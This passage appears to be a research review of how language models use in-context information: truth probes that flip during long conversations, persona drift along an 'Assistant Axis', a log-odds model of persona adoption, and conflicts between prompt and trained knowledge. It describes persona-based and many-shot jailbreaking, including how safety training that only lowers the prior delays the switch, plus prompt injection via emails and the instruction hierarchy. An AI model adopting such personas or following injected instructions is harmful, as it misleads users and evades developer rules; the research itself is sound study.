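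Arditi tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and is normally about 90% accurate on the grid. Zeroing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to about 40%, and zeroing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30%. With 32 random heads zeroed, accuracy was still about 85%. The grid was still visible in the plot after the induction heads were zeroed, but not after the previous-token heads were.

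The four-word ring shows how previous-token heads could produce such a picture. If the four words start as vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, all pairs are equally far apart and no ring is visible. The word before "apple" in a walk is always "car" or "water", so a head that copies the preceding word will, on average, add half of each to "apple". Once the other three words are mixed in the same way, the squared distance between neighbours falls from 2 to 1, while the squared distance between words on opposite sides of the ring stays at 2. These are the squared distances in the square that has neighbouring words at adjacent corners. Arditi did this for the grid, starting with 16 random vectors, and one round of mixing made the grid visible.

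This doesn't settle the matter, because a by-product can still be useful. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the three dimensions that held most of the grid and left the heads alone. Accuracy dropped from 89% to 70%, whereas removing three random dimensions had no effect. Removing the top 32 copying heads instead left accuracy at 28%, and removing the grid's dimensions as well lowered it to 20%, just above chance. The copying heads seem to account for most of the accuracy, with part of their effect passing through the grid. Arditi also acknowledges that the by-product account doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only much later in the prompt, when previous-token heads are active from the start.

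Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave a model prompts that mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When a prompt contained equal amounts of each, they found both arrangements in the model's activations, in perpendicular subspaces. They then computed the average difference between activations on grid prompts and on ring prompts. Adding five times this vector to the activations on new ring prompts moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and inference about the whole structure operate together. Their steering result supports this better than their patching result, in which copying a late-layer vector from one prompt into another transferred nearly the whole preference for one graph. The patching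 result is weaker evidence because a vector so close to the output may already contain the predicted word, whatever mechanism produced it.

### Representations that a model builds but can't use

If the prompt has really given the words new meanings, the model should be able to use those meanings for more than continuing the list. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The paper defines a representation as *inert* in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

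Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, followed by role tags, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, and longer walks didn't close the gap. The map was about equally good in both versions, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

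The second test required the map. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as moving from each word to the word two rows below it, and then asked about a new word. The two words in each pair are never next to each other in the walk, so copying can't produce the answer. The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid and did poorly on most other versions. When the prompt instead listed every word's coordinates, some models scored over 75%, so the rule itself was not too hard for them. The map was also less distinct in the words' vectors when they appeared in the examples than when they appeared in the walk, so it had apparently not carried over to the part of the prompt where it was needed.

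Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Most of these models were good at naming the next word, even with the walk in the user's message. They did better than the open models on the rules when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the failures on grids are weak evidence about current systems.

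### Facts by order of mention

Prompts rarely use random walks to give words new roles. Most use ordinary statements such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." To answer what Bob eats, the model has to find the right statement. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that the models represent the statement by its place in the order of mention rather than by the name in it.

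Zhou recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, and changed the question from one about the first fact to one about the second. The vector moved in nearly the same direction whichever names the prompt contained. When Zhou reversed the order of the two facts and kept the questions the same, the direction reversed too. This fits a simple formula:

h = c + a_p

Here c depends on the prompt, and a_p is an "address" that depends only on whether the question concerns the first fact, the second, and so on. The difference a_2 − a_1, which Zhou calls an *ordinal vector*, should therefore have the same effect in any prompt. Adding it to c + a_1 gives c + a_2, and the model should then answer from that prompt's second fact.

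To test this, Zhou averaged the ordinal vectors over one set of prompts and added the averages in new prompts with different names and foods. One list began with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth. Adding the "first to second" vector should make the model answer "amaranth" when asked about Petra. Across lists of four facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended wrong answer in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced that answer.

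When a sentence has two subjects, a name's position in the text can differ from the position of its fact. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each of the three models, the vector after a question about such a text was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

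In a prompt like this, "Bob" works partly as a pointer to a position in the list, and the list determines what is at that position. Some positions are harder to reach than others. The addresses of later facts are closer together, and in Qwen the ordinal vectors worked best for the first fact and less well towards the middle. The evidence comes from short lists and paragraphs. The formula also fits some models much better than others, with the addresses accounting for 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen but only 29% in Gemma. Names also matter in the early layers, before the order of mention becomes the main factor.

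### Truth on opposite day

A fact about what Bob eats has no competition from training. Lampinen and colleagues studied claims that do, using the factuality direction that they had fitted to Gemma 3 27B's activations at the words "Yes" and "No". The direction gives every answer a score, φ, which is high if the answer looks true. To summarise a set of questions, they compared the right answer to each, a⁺, with the wrong one, a⁻:

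margin = sum over questions q of φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)

Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the direction gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −3. This question adds 5 to the margin. If a prompt changes the scores to −1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes", the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means the direction now ranks wrong answers above right ones.

A three-turn exchange made the margin negative. The user declared that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two sample questions with false answers followed. False answers to new questions about basic science then scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also flipped.

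This is weak evidence that the prompt changed anything about truth. In ordinary use, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a direction fitted on ordinary prompts could track either. The two answers differ on opposite-day prompts, and there the direction followed the answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to track the true answer in both. They used this more robust direction for the experiments on longer conversations.

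### Conversations that flip some facts and not others

The researchers put two conversations into Gemma's prompt as though Gemma had produced them. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the assistant started by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god.

Over both conversations, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it turned negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar pattern, as its accuracy in percent shows:

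| Questions about | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The chakras conversation deserves more weight, partly because the "right" answers about consciousness are debatable. Gemma had not written the original replies, but the flip was much the same when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma reply. The flip was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and hardly appeared in the 4-billion-parameter one.

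A story had much less effect than a conversation. When Gemma's prompt instead contained a request for a story and the assistant's tale about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story's claims barely moved. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved it more, but still far less than the conversations had. The stories were about as far-fetched as the conversations, but only in the conversations was the assistant speaking for itself.

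The flips could also reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the factuality scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers also added one more exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user announced that the conversation had been an evaluation and the assistant criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also lowered the margin for general facts, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

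The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. For this test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token just before the answer, where it can still affect what the model says. Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes in an empty prompt, but more likely to say no to questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it had the same effect as in an empty prompt. So a defender who reads or steers along a fixed direction can't assume that the result of a check in one long conversation will hold in another.

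### What a flipped probe can show

When a probe's output flips, what the model represents as true may have changed. Or the probe may have been measuring something else that matched truth in the examples used to fit it. The opposite day experiment revealed one such mismatch, and other experiments have revealed more.

If *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) is right, no amount of data from a model that complies with its instructions can separate "this is true" from "this is the prescribed answer" when the two always coincide. A probe trained on such data will pass every test on similar data, then fail when the true and prescribed answers differ. In one of the paper's experiments, a standard truth probe failed because it used the wrong direction, but the information was still there, and a probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered the true answer perfectly from the same model's final layer.

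How well a truth probe works also depends on which token it reads. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a standard truth probe on personas that make false claims. The probe scored 0.63 when it read the last token of the statement and 0.90 when it read the token that ends the turn, where 0.5 is chance. Adding questions that the model had to answer with the opposite of the truth made the probe even more robust.

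*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that a probe can fail outside the setting it was trained on, this time in Llama-3.3-70B. When a probe trained on one kind of lying was tested on other kinds of true and false statements, it had only a 28% chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one (an AUROC of 0.28). A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. So one direction does work across all these settings, although training on a single setting may not find it.

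These results don't explain away the flips in Gemma, because Lampinen and colleagues had already trained their direction on opposite-day prompts and it still reversed in long conversations. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen2.5-7B with short factual answers: the output of a probe fitted on the first turn and left unchanged moved with the answer the model kept after the user's next message. But a flip along one direction doesn't show that the activations no longer encode the truth. To show that, researchers would have to fit new probes inside the flipped conversations and find that none could recover it.

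### Changed belief or role-play?

There are two main readings of the conversational flips. On one, the conversation changes something like the model's beliefs, so that it comes to treat the claims about chakras as true. On the other, the model continues the part that the prompt has given the assistant, and the direction tracks what is true according to that character. (Some researchers describe the same shifts as Bayesian updating, with the prompt as evidence about what situation the text comes from.)

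Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play, and most of their results fit it better than a change in belief. A belief shouldn't switch whenever the speaker changes in a scripted argument, or largely return to normal when the assistant is asked to review its own conduct. The small effect of stories also makes sense if the assistant's role matters more than the claims in the prompt. The replayed conversations are less decisive because the model reads its own earlier replies as text anyway, so both explanations predict that someone else's replies could have the same effect.

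In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Darwin. They compared false claims that the character would have accepted with false claims that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an ether. The model adopted the character's identity in every test, but the scores from truth probes on its activations changed little. They shifted slightly towards the character's beliefs. For all 15 characters, the false claims that the character would have accepted lost less of their truth score than those the character would have rejected.

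Training could have a much larger effect than prompting. Sturgeon and colleagues put the probe scores on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Ordinary training on a character's answers raised the scores of false claims of the character's era by only 0.05. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. This raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model maintained its false claims 56% of the time, against 14% for the model with ordinary character training. A third method, which trained the model on a character's values and on descriptions of itself in that role, raised the score by only 0.12, but the model maintained its claims 62% of the time. Probe scores therefore don't measure how often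 a model maintains its claims when challenged, and a case that its beliefs had changed would need both kinds of evidence.

It is unclear why a prompt had so little effect on the probes here and so much in Gemma. The models, probes and prompts all differ. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly told the model who to be, whereas in the replayed conversations the assistant had already made the disputed claims over several turns. Testing whether Gemma defends its flipped answers and draws further conclusions from them would help separate the explanations.

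### Persona directions and drift

If the assistant role matters this much, it should be detectable in the activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over its answers in each role. The role averages differed mainly along one direction, which was very similar in the three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, ghosts and bards were at the other, and the models' default behaviour was close to the consultants' end.

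They defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation in default behaviour minus the average over all the roles. Steering along this axis changed how the model presented itself. When they asked Qwen to be an economist and then asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. With some steering away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With strong steering, the models often became mystical and theatrical.

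Conversations can move a model along this axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosures by the user and demands that the model describe its inner experience typically triggered the drift. The consciousness conversation in the Gemma experiments closely resembles these conversations.

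A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the message it had just received, rather than on drift that built up slowly. From the content of the user's latest message alone, Lu and colleagues could predict 53–77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This dependence on the latest message fits the quick reversals in the scripted argument and in the chakras conversation. The link between the two sets of findings is still an inference, because Lu and colleagues measured only personas and Lampinen and colleagues measured only factuality.

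The part a model plays also affects which requests it will refuse. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply. These produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when the same questions came without a persona. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly. In another test, they gave the model a role and a harmless question on the first turn, then a harmful question on the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The model gave harmful answers more often as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

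## How does a prompt's evidence weigh against what the model already knows?

Some prompts override what a model learned in training, and others hardly affect its answers. One explanation is that the model treats the prompt as evidence. Training gives it a starting probability for each way of continuing the text, and every example in the prompt raises or lowers that probability. A formula based on this idea predicts, for some models and personas, how many examples it takes to switch the model's behaviour. The explanation works less well when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, because the wording of the question can then matter more than the evidence.

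### Inference over latent concepts

The explanation goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They started from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography, for example, keeps giving names, nationalities and occupations, so a model can predict its next word better if it infers what kind of document it is reading. They called this hidden factor a *latent concept*, and argued that a model makes the same inference when it reads examples in a prompt:

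p(y|x) = sum over concepts c of p(y|c) · p(c|x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible continuation. The first factor is the probability of y if concept c is the right one, and it also depends on the query if the prompt ends with one. The second factor, p(c|x), is the probability of c given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(x|c) · p(c). The *prior*, p(c), is how probable the concept was before the prompt, and the *likelihood*, p(x|c), is how well the concept predicts the prompt.

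Suppose a prompt gives two examples, that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". Suppose also that there are only two possible concepts, sentences about nationality with a prior of 10% and sentences about occupation with a prior of 90%. "Polish" has a probability of 80% under nationality and zero under occupation, so without any examples the model gives it 8%. If each example is nine times as likely under nationality as under occupation, the first example moves the odds of nationality from 1:9 to 1:1 and raises the probability of "Polish" to 40%. The second moves the odds to 9:1 and raises the probability to 72%.

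Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can work even though prompts contain jumps that are rare in real documents. A biography, for example, seldom moves from one person's nationality straight to another person's name. The model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided that each example does more to identify the right concept than the jumps do to obscure it. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training data exactly, that the data included the right concept, and that a simple process called a hidden Markov model generated the text.

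They then trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind, and the networks did learn from examples in the prompt. But larger networks learned better from the prompt than smaller ones that were equally good at predicting the training text. The theory doesn't explain this difference, because it deals only with the distribution of the training data.

### A formula for log odds

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, so their logarithms add. In the Marie Curie example, the natural log of the odds goes from −2.2 to 0 to 2.2. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used this to put examples and steering into one equation for the log odds that a model adopts a persona:

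log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- b is the log odds before any examples or steering. It is negative for a persona that the model normally avoids.
- N is the number of examples in the prompt, all of which match the persona.
- γ (gamma) sets how much evidence the examples carry.
- α (alpha) is a discount. If it is 0, every example counts equally, and if it is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.
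- m is the strength of steering, and a is the change in log odds for each unit of it.

The probability of the persona's answer is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise.

Steering gets its own term because of the linear representation hypothesis. If the log odds of a concept depend linearly on how far an activation lies along the concept's direction, then adding m copies of that direction changes the log odds by the same amount in every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as changing the prior and examples as providing evidence.

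The researchers tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona has a dataset of 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement, and the persona would answer "yes" to half and "no" to the rest. They put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, steered the model at various strengths, and recorded the probability it gave to the persona's answer to a new question.

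For each persona, they fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and used them to predict the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 on average. It was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona's answer became the more likely one.

### Sudden switches and many-shot jailbreaking

This crossover comes where the log odds are zero. Solving the formula for N gives

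N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

For a persona with b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, N* = (6/1.5)² = 16 examples without steering. Steering with a·m = 3 halves the gap the examples have to close, so N* falls to (3/1.5)² = 4.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with a·m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 9 | 18% | 82% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% |
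| 25 | 82% | 99% |
| 36 | 95% | 99.8% |

The log odds rise by 1.5 from each row to the next. Without steering, this adds less than one percentage point at the top of the table and 32 points on each side of the crossover. The evidence builds up gradually, but the behaviour seems to switch because probabilities near 0% or 100% barely respond to it. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) also reports *phase changes* of this kind and suggests that the model may be searching among separate hypotheses.

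*Many-shot jailbreaking*, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, exploits this build-up. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant behaving in ways its training discourages, and the model continues the pattern. Bigelow and colleagues reproduced the earlier learning curves, then fitted their formula to them.

If the formula holds, testing a model with a few examples in the prompt reveals little about how it will respond to many. In the table, the persona's answer appears 5% of the time with four examples and 82% of the time with 25, so a tester who stopped at four would miss most of what an attacker could do. Safety training that only lowers the prior delays the switch without preventing it. Lowering b from −6 to −12 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 64, which still fit easily in a modern prompt. To prevent the switch at any length, training would have to bring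 γ close to zero, so that examples stop counting as evidence. A company that runs the model can also steer it away from the persona. In the example with b = −6, steering with a·m = −3 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 36.

The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B as well as it fitted the smaller model, with a correlation of 0.98, but the larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples. A more capable model may therefore need fewer examples to adopt a persona. But the experiments measured yes/no answers about a persona's opinions, and a model that agrees with a ruthless statement may still refuse to help with a crime.

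### What a good fit leaves open

The held-out tests covered new steering strengths but not new personas. A researcher would have to measure the model's behaviour on a new persona and refit the four constants before predicting the crossover for it. The formula also describes averages over many random sets of examples better than it describes individual prompts.

The fit also doesn't show that the model computes posterior probabilities. With two possible answers, softmax makes the log odds equal to the difference between their scores. Anything that changes this difference steadily will produce an S-shaped curve, whether or not the model represents a probability for the persona. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds should grow in proportion to N if the examples are independent and all fit the persona equally well. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount α, which doesn't come from Bayes' rule, because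 earlier studies had found that models learn more slowly than this from long prompts.

Some evidence suggests that the model infers more than a preferred word. Half of the persona's answers are "yes" and half are "no", so the model can't produce the result by making one answer more likely. It has to combine the pattern in the examples with the meaning of the new statement. The formula also worked outside the personas, with a correlation of 0.96 when the model had to learn permuted labels for the sentiment of financial news. It was less accurate for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science (0.87). It failed under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained.

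Ordinary text is harder to model because it doesn't consist of equally informative examples. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked after every sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped below. One sentence can change the ratings a lot while the next may not change them at all, so the number of sentences can't be used as N. The researchers still describe the model as updating beliefs, but they didn't fit the log-odds formula to the stories.

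Linear probes on the story's activations could predict the ratings, even when the prompt had not mentioned emotions. Steering had messier effects than in the persona experiments. Adding a direction for sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and these side effects were generally larger for emotions that the model represented as similar. A formula that weighs one persona against its opposite cannot account for effects on a third concept.

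### When the prompt contradicts a trained fact

The simplest way to test a conflict between prompt and memory is to state in the prompt that the capital of Poland is London, then ask the model for the capital of Poland. On the Bayesian account, the answer should depend on how strongly training established "Warsaw" and how much evidence the prompt gives for "London".

Some results suggest that models adopt a prompt's false claims more often when the subject was rarer in their training data. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject appeared in training. Each model answered a question, then saw a false statement and answered again. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 95% of the most obscure third of subjects and 71% of the best-known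 third. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 85% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, adopting the false answer almost every time.

The amount of evidence matters too. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, increased the amount of misleading context in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt eightfold. The share of answers that followed the context rose from 49% to 74%, and the share that followed training fell from 34% to 17%. The log odds of following the context rather than training, calculated from their results, were 0.38, 0.58, 0.89 and 1.46 for one, two, four and eight units of context. The second unit added about 0.19 and the last four about 0.14 each, so the returns diminished, as with the personas.

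Other results are hard to explain as a weighing of evidence. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the capitals test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 47,299 prompts. They then inserted an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, the same kind of filler lowered the share by up to 39 percentage points. A passage elaborating on the false claim made every model more likely to follow the prompt.

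The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of trained answers from Qwen3-14B by 95 percentage points. The false statement and the country were the same in both versions.

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models gave the trained answer more often, partly because the smaller ones had learned fewer of the facts. Some couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a misleading prompt. The correlation between a model's size and how often it gave the trained answer was about 0.8 for facts about authors, athletes and companies, but only 0.4 to 0.5 for capitals and official languages, which most of the models had learned. Further training after the base model had no consistent effect, making the Ministral Instruct models rely more on memory and the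 Qwen3 models less.

An explicit instruction can matter more than a fact's popularity. The table shows the percentage of the time each model in Jeripity Venkata's study gave the false answer. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | False statement, then question | After the model's own earlier answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
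| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

The first column overstates how easily a false statement overrides knowledge, because the models could answer only 40–62% of the questions correctly without the false statement. But in a version where the user's message quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model gave the false answer to 98% of the questions it had previously got right. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a system prompt telling the model to check unverified claims might give partial protection, though the study didn't test this against anyone trying to get around the instruction.

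An instruction to use the document isn't evidence that the document is true. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the instruction is evidence about the task, from which the model infers that the user wants to know what the document says. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any effect of wording could count as evidence about some latent task. The task does change how much a conflict between the document and the model's knowledge matters. According to *Task Matters* (2025), conflicts have little effect on tasks that need little knowledge and substantially impair those that need a lot.

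### The parts of the model that carry each side

In the question about Poland, attention can supply "London" from the prompt, while "Warsaw" comes mainly from the feed-forward layers. *ParamMute* (2025) suppressed the feed-forward layers that were most active when a model ignored its context. This made answers that ignored the context less likely, which suggests that these layers help cause them. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that also accept images. When a picture contradicted common knowledge, attention pushed the answer towards what the picture showed, while feed-forward layers pushed it towards what the model had learned in training.

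However, some attention heads help to retrieve the answer the model learned in training. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) called these *memory heads* and distinguished them from *context heads*, which bring in the prompt's answer. Both kinds were in later layers, and removing one kind made the model rely more on the other source. The heads' location agrees with Fouilhé and colleagues' results. When they converted the vector after each layer into a prediction, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

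But a head doesn't keep the same role in every prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in a small Gemma model. Switching off one head made the prompt's false answer 13 percentage points more likely when the prompt gave it in a single sentence, but 17 points less likely when the prompt supported it with a coherent passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

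The effects of switching off several attention heads don't simply add up. With a misleading passage in the prompt, the model gave the answer it learned in training a probability of 3%. Switching off the head with the largest effect raised this to 12%. Switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%. Li and colleagues think that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. Their method therefore runs the model twice. It saves the outputs of selected heads in an unmodified first run, then adds scaled copies of them in the second.

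### A direction for relying on the prompt

Even if many heads and layers supply the answers, a single direction might control the choice between them. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context", then patched attention outputs between prompts that differed only in this instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer appeared only around layer 24, so the earlier layers seemed to carry the choice of whether to use the context or prior knowledge.

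At layer 16, they searched for a direction u of length 1 such that swapping only the component along u would switch the answer. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set this component by hand:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + k·u

The middle term removes the activation h's component along u, and the last term adds a component with a chosen value k. With k = 6 the model should answer from the prompt, and with k = −6 from memory. The model gave the right answer in both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the model without the special training. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

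Lou and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, in a smaller test, on larger ones. They took the average activation at the end of questions asked alone, subtracted the average when a false passage came before the question, and added multiples of the difference to the model's activations. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the share of answers that matched what the model learned in training from 33% to 81%. Subtracting them instead raised the share that matched the prompt from 53% to 65%.

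Steering along this direction also helped in tasks where the model had to use documents or earlier conversations. On a test with deliberately false documents, steering towards the context raised Llama's score from 62% to 82%, but it added only about one point on a test of following formatting rules. When the context didn't conflict with what the model already knew, steering either way lowered accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. In *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of programming tasks, steering between trained and prompted knowledge had mixed success.

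The direction that Lou and colleagues computed from conflicting passages may partly capture the mere presence of a passage. Directions they computed from irrelevant or agreeing passages were very similar to it, with cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions). But the direction from conflicting passages steered the model's choice better, so it seems to also capture something specific to conflict.

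### Does the unedited model use such a direction?

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) exchanged values that occur naturally in models' activations to test whether the models rely on such a direction when nobody steers them. Their prompts presented the claim that grass is purple either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B went along with definite claims about 90% of the time and with rumours about 14% of the time. This fits the Bayesian account, since a rumour is weaker evidence.

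They found a direction for authority from prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction couldn't simply encode the model's choice in a conflict. Then they took matched pairs of conflicting prompts, one stating the claim confidently and one presenting it as a rumour, and swapped the component along this direction at eight layers. The swap closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Swapping along random directions closed almost none of it.

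These percentages add the swap's effects on both prompts in each pair. At 100%, the model would follow the two kinds of claim equally often. If the component carried the entire effect of authority, the swap would reverse the gap and score 200%. On average, the swap therefore moved the model's behaviour on each prompt only 15–34% of the way towards its behaviour on the other. The direction contributes to the choice in these models, but most of the effect of authority must reach the output in other ways.

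The direction from the colour questions also transferred poorly to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, it closed 9% of the gap, while a direction from the material questions closed 57%. On facts about states and countries, a direction from one subject separated confident claims from rumours almost perfectly in the other, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But swapping the component along that direction at any single layer hardly changed the answers. Shih and colleagues didn't try swapping at several layers at once for these facts, although doing so for the colour questions had a much larger effect than swapping at one layer.

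## How does a model tell who is speaking?

Whether a model should follow an instruction depends on who sent it. A request to forward all emails is legitimate when the user types it, but probably an attack when it arrives inside an email. The words may be identical, so the model has to represent their source as well as their content. Role tags supply that information, but in the open models that researchers have examined, a text's style often affects how the activations represent its source more than its tag does.

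### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges. They worked at OpenAI, and proposed ranking messages by source:

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| System message, from the developer | Set the task, the rules and the available tools |
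| User message | Direct the work within those rules |
| Tool output, such as a web page | Supply information, but give no orders |

A model should still follow many lower-ranked instructions. Wallace and colleagues call an instruction *aligned* if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and *misaligned* if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a request to act as a gardening adviser is misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where possible and otherwise refuse. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in web pages and other tool output as misaligned.

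They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. This improved robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack not in the training data. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Others have since extended the idea, for example to five levels in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

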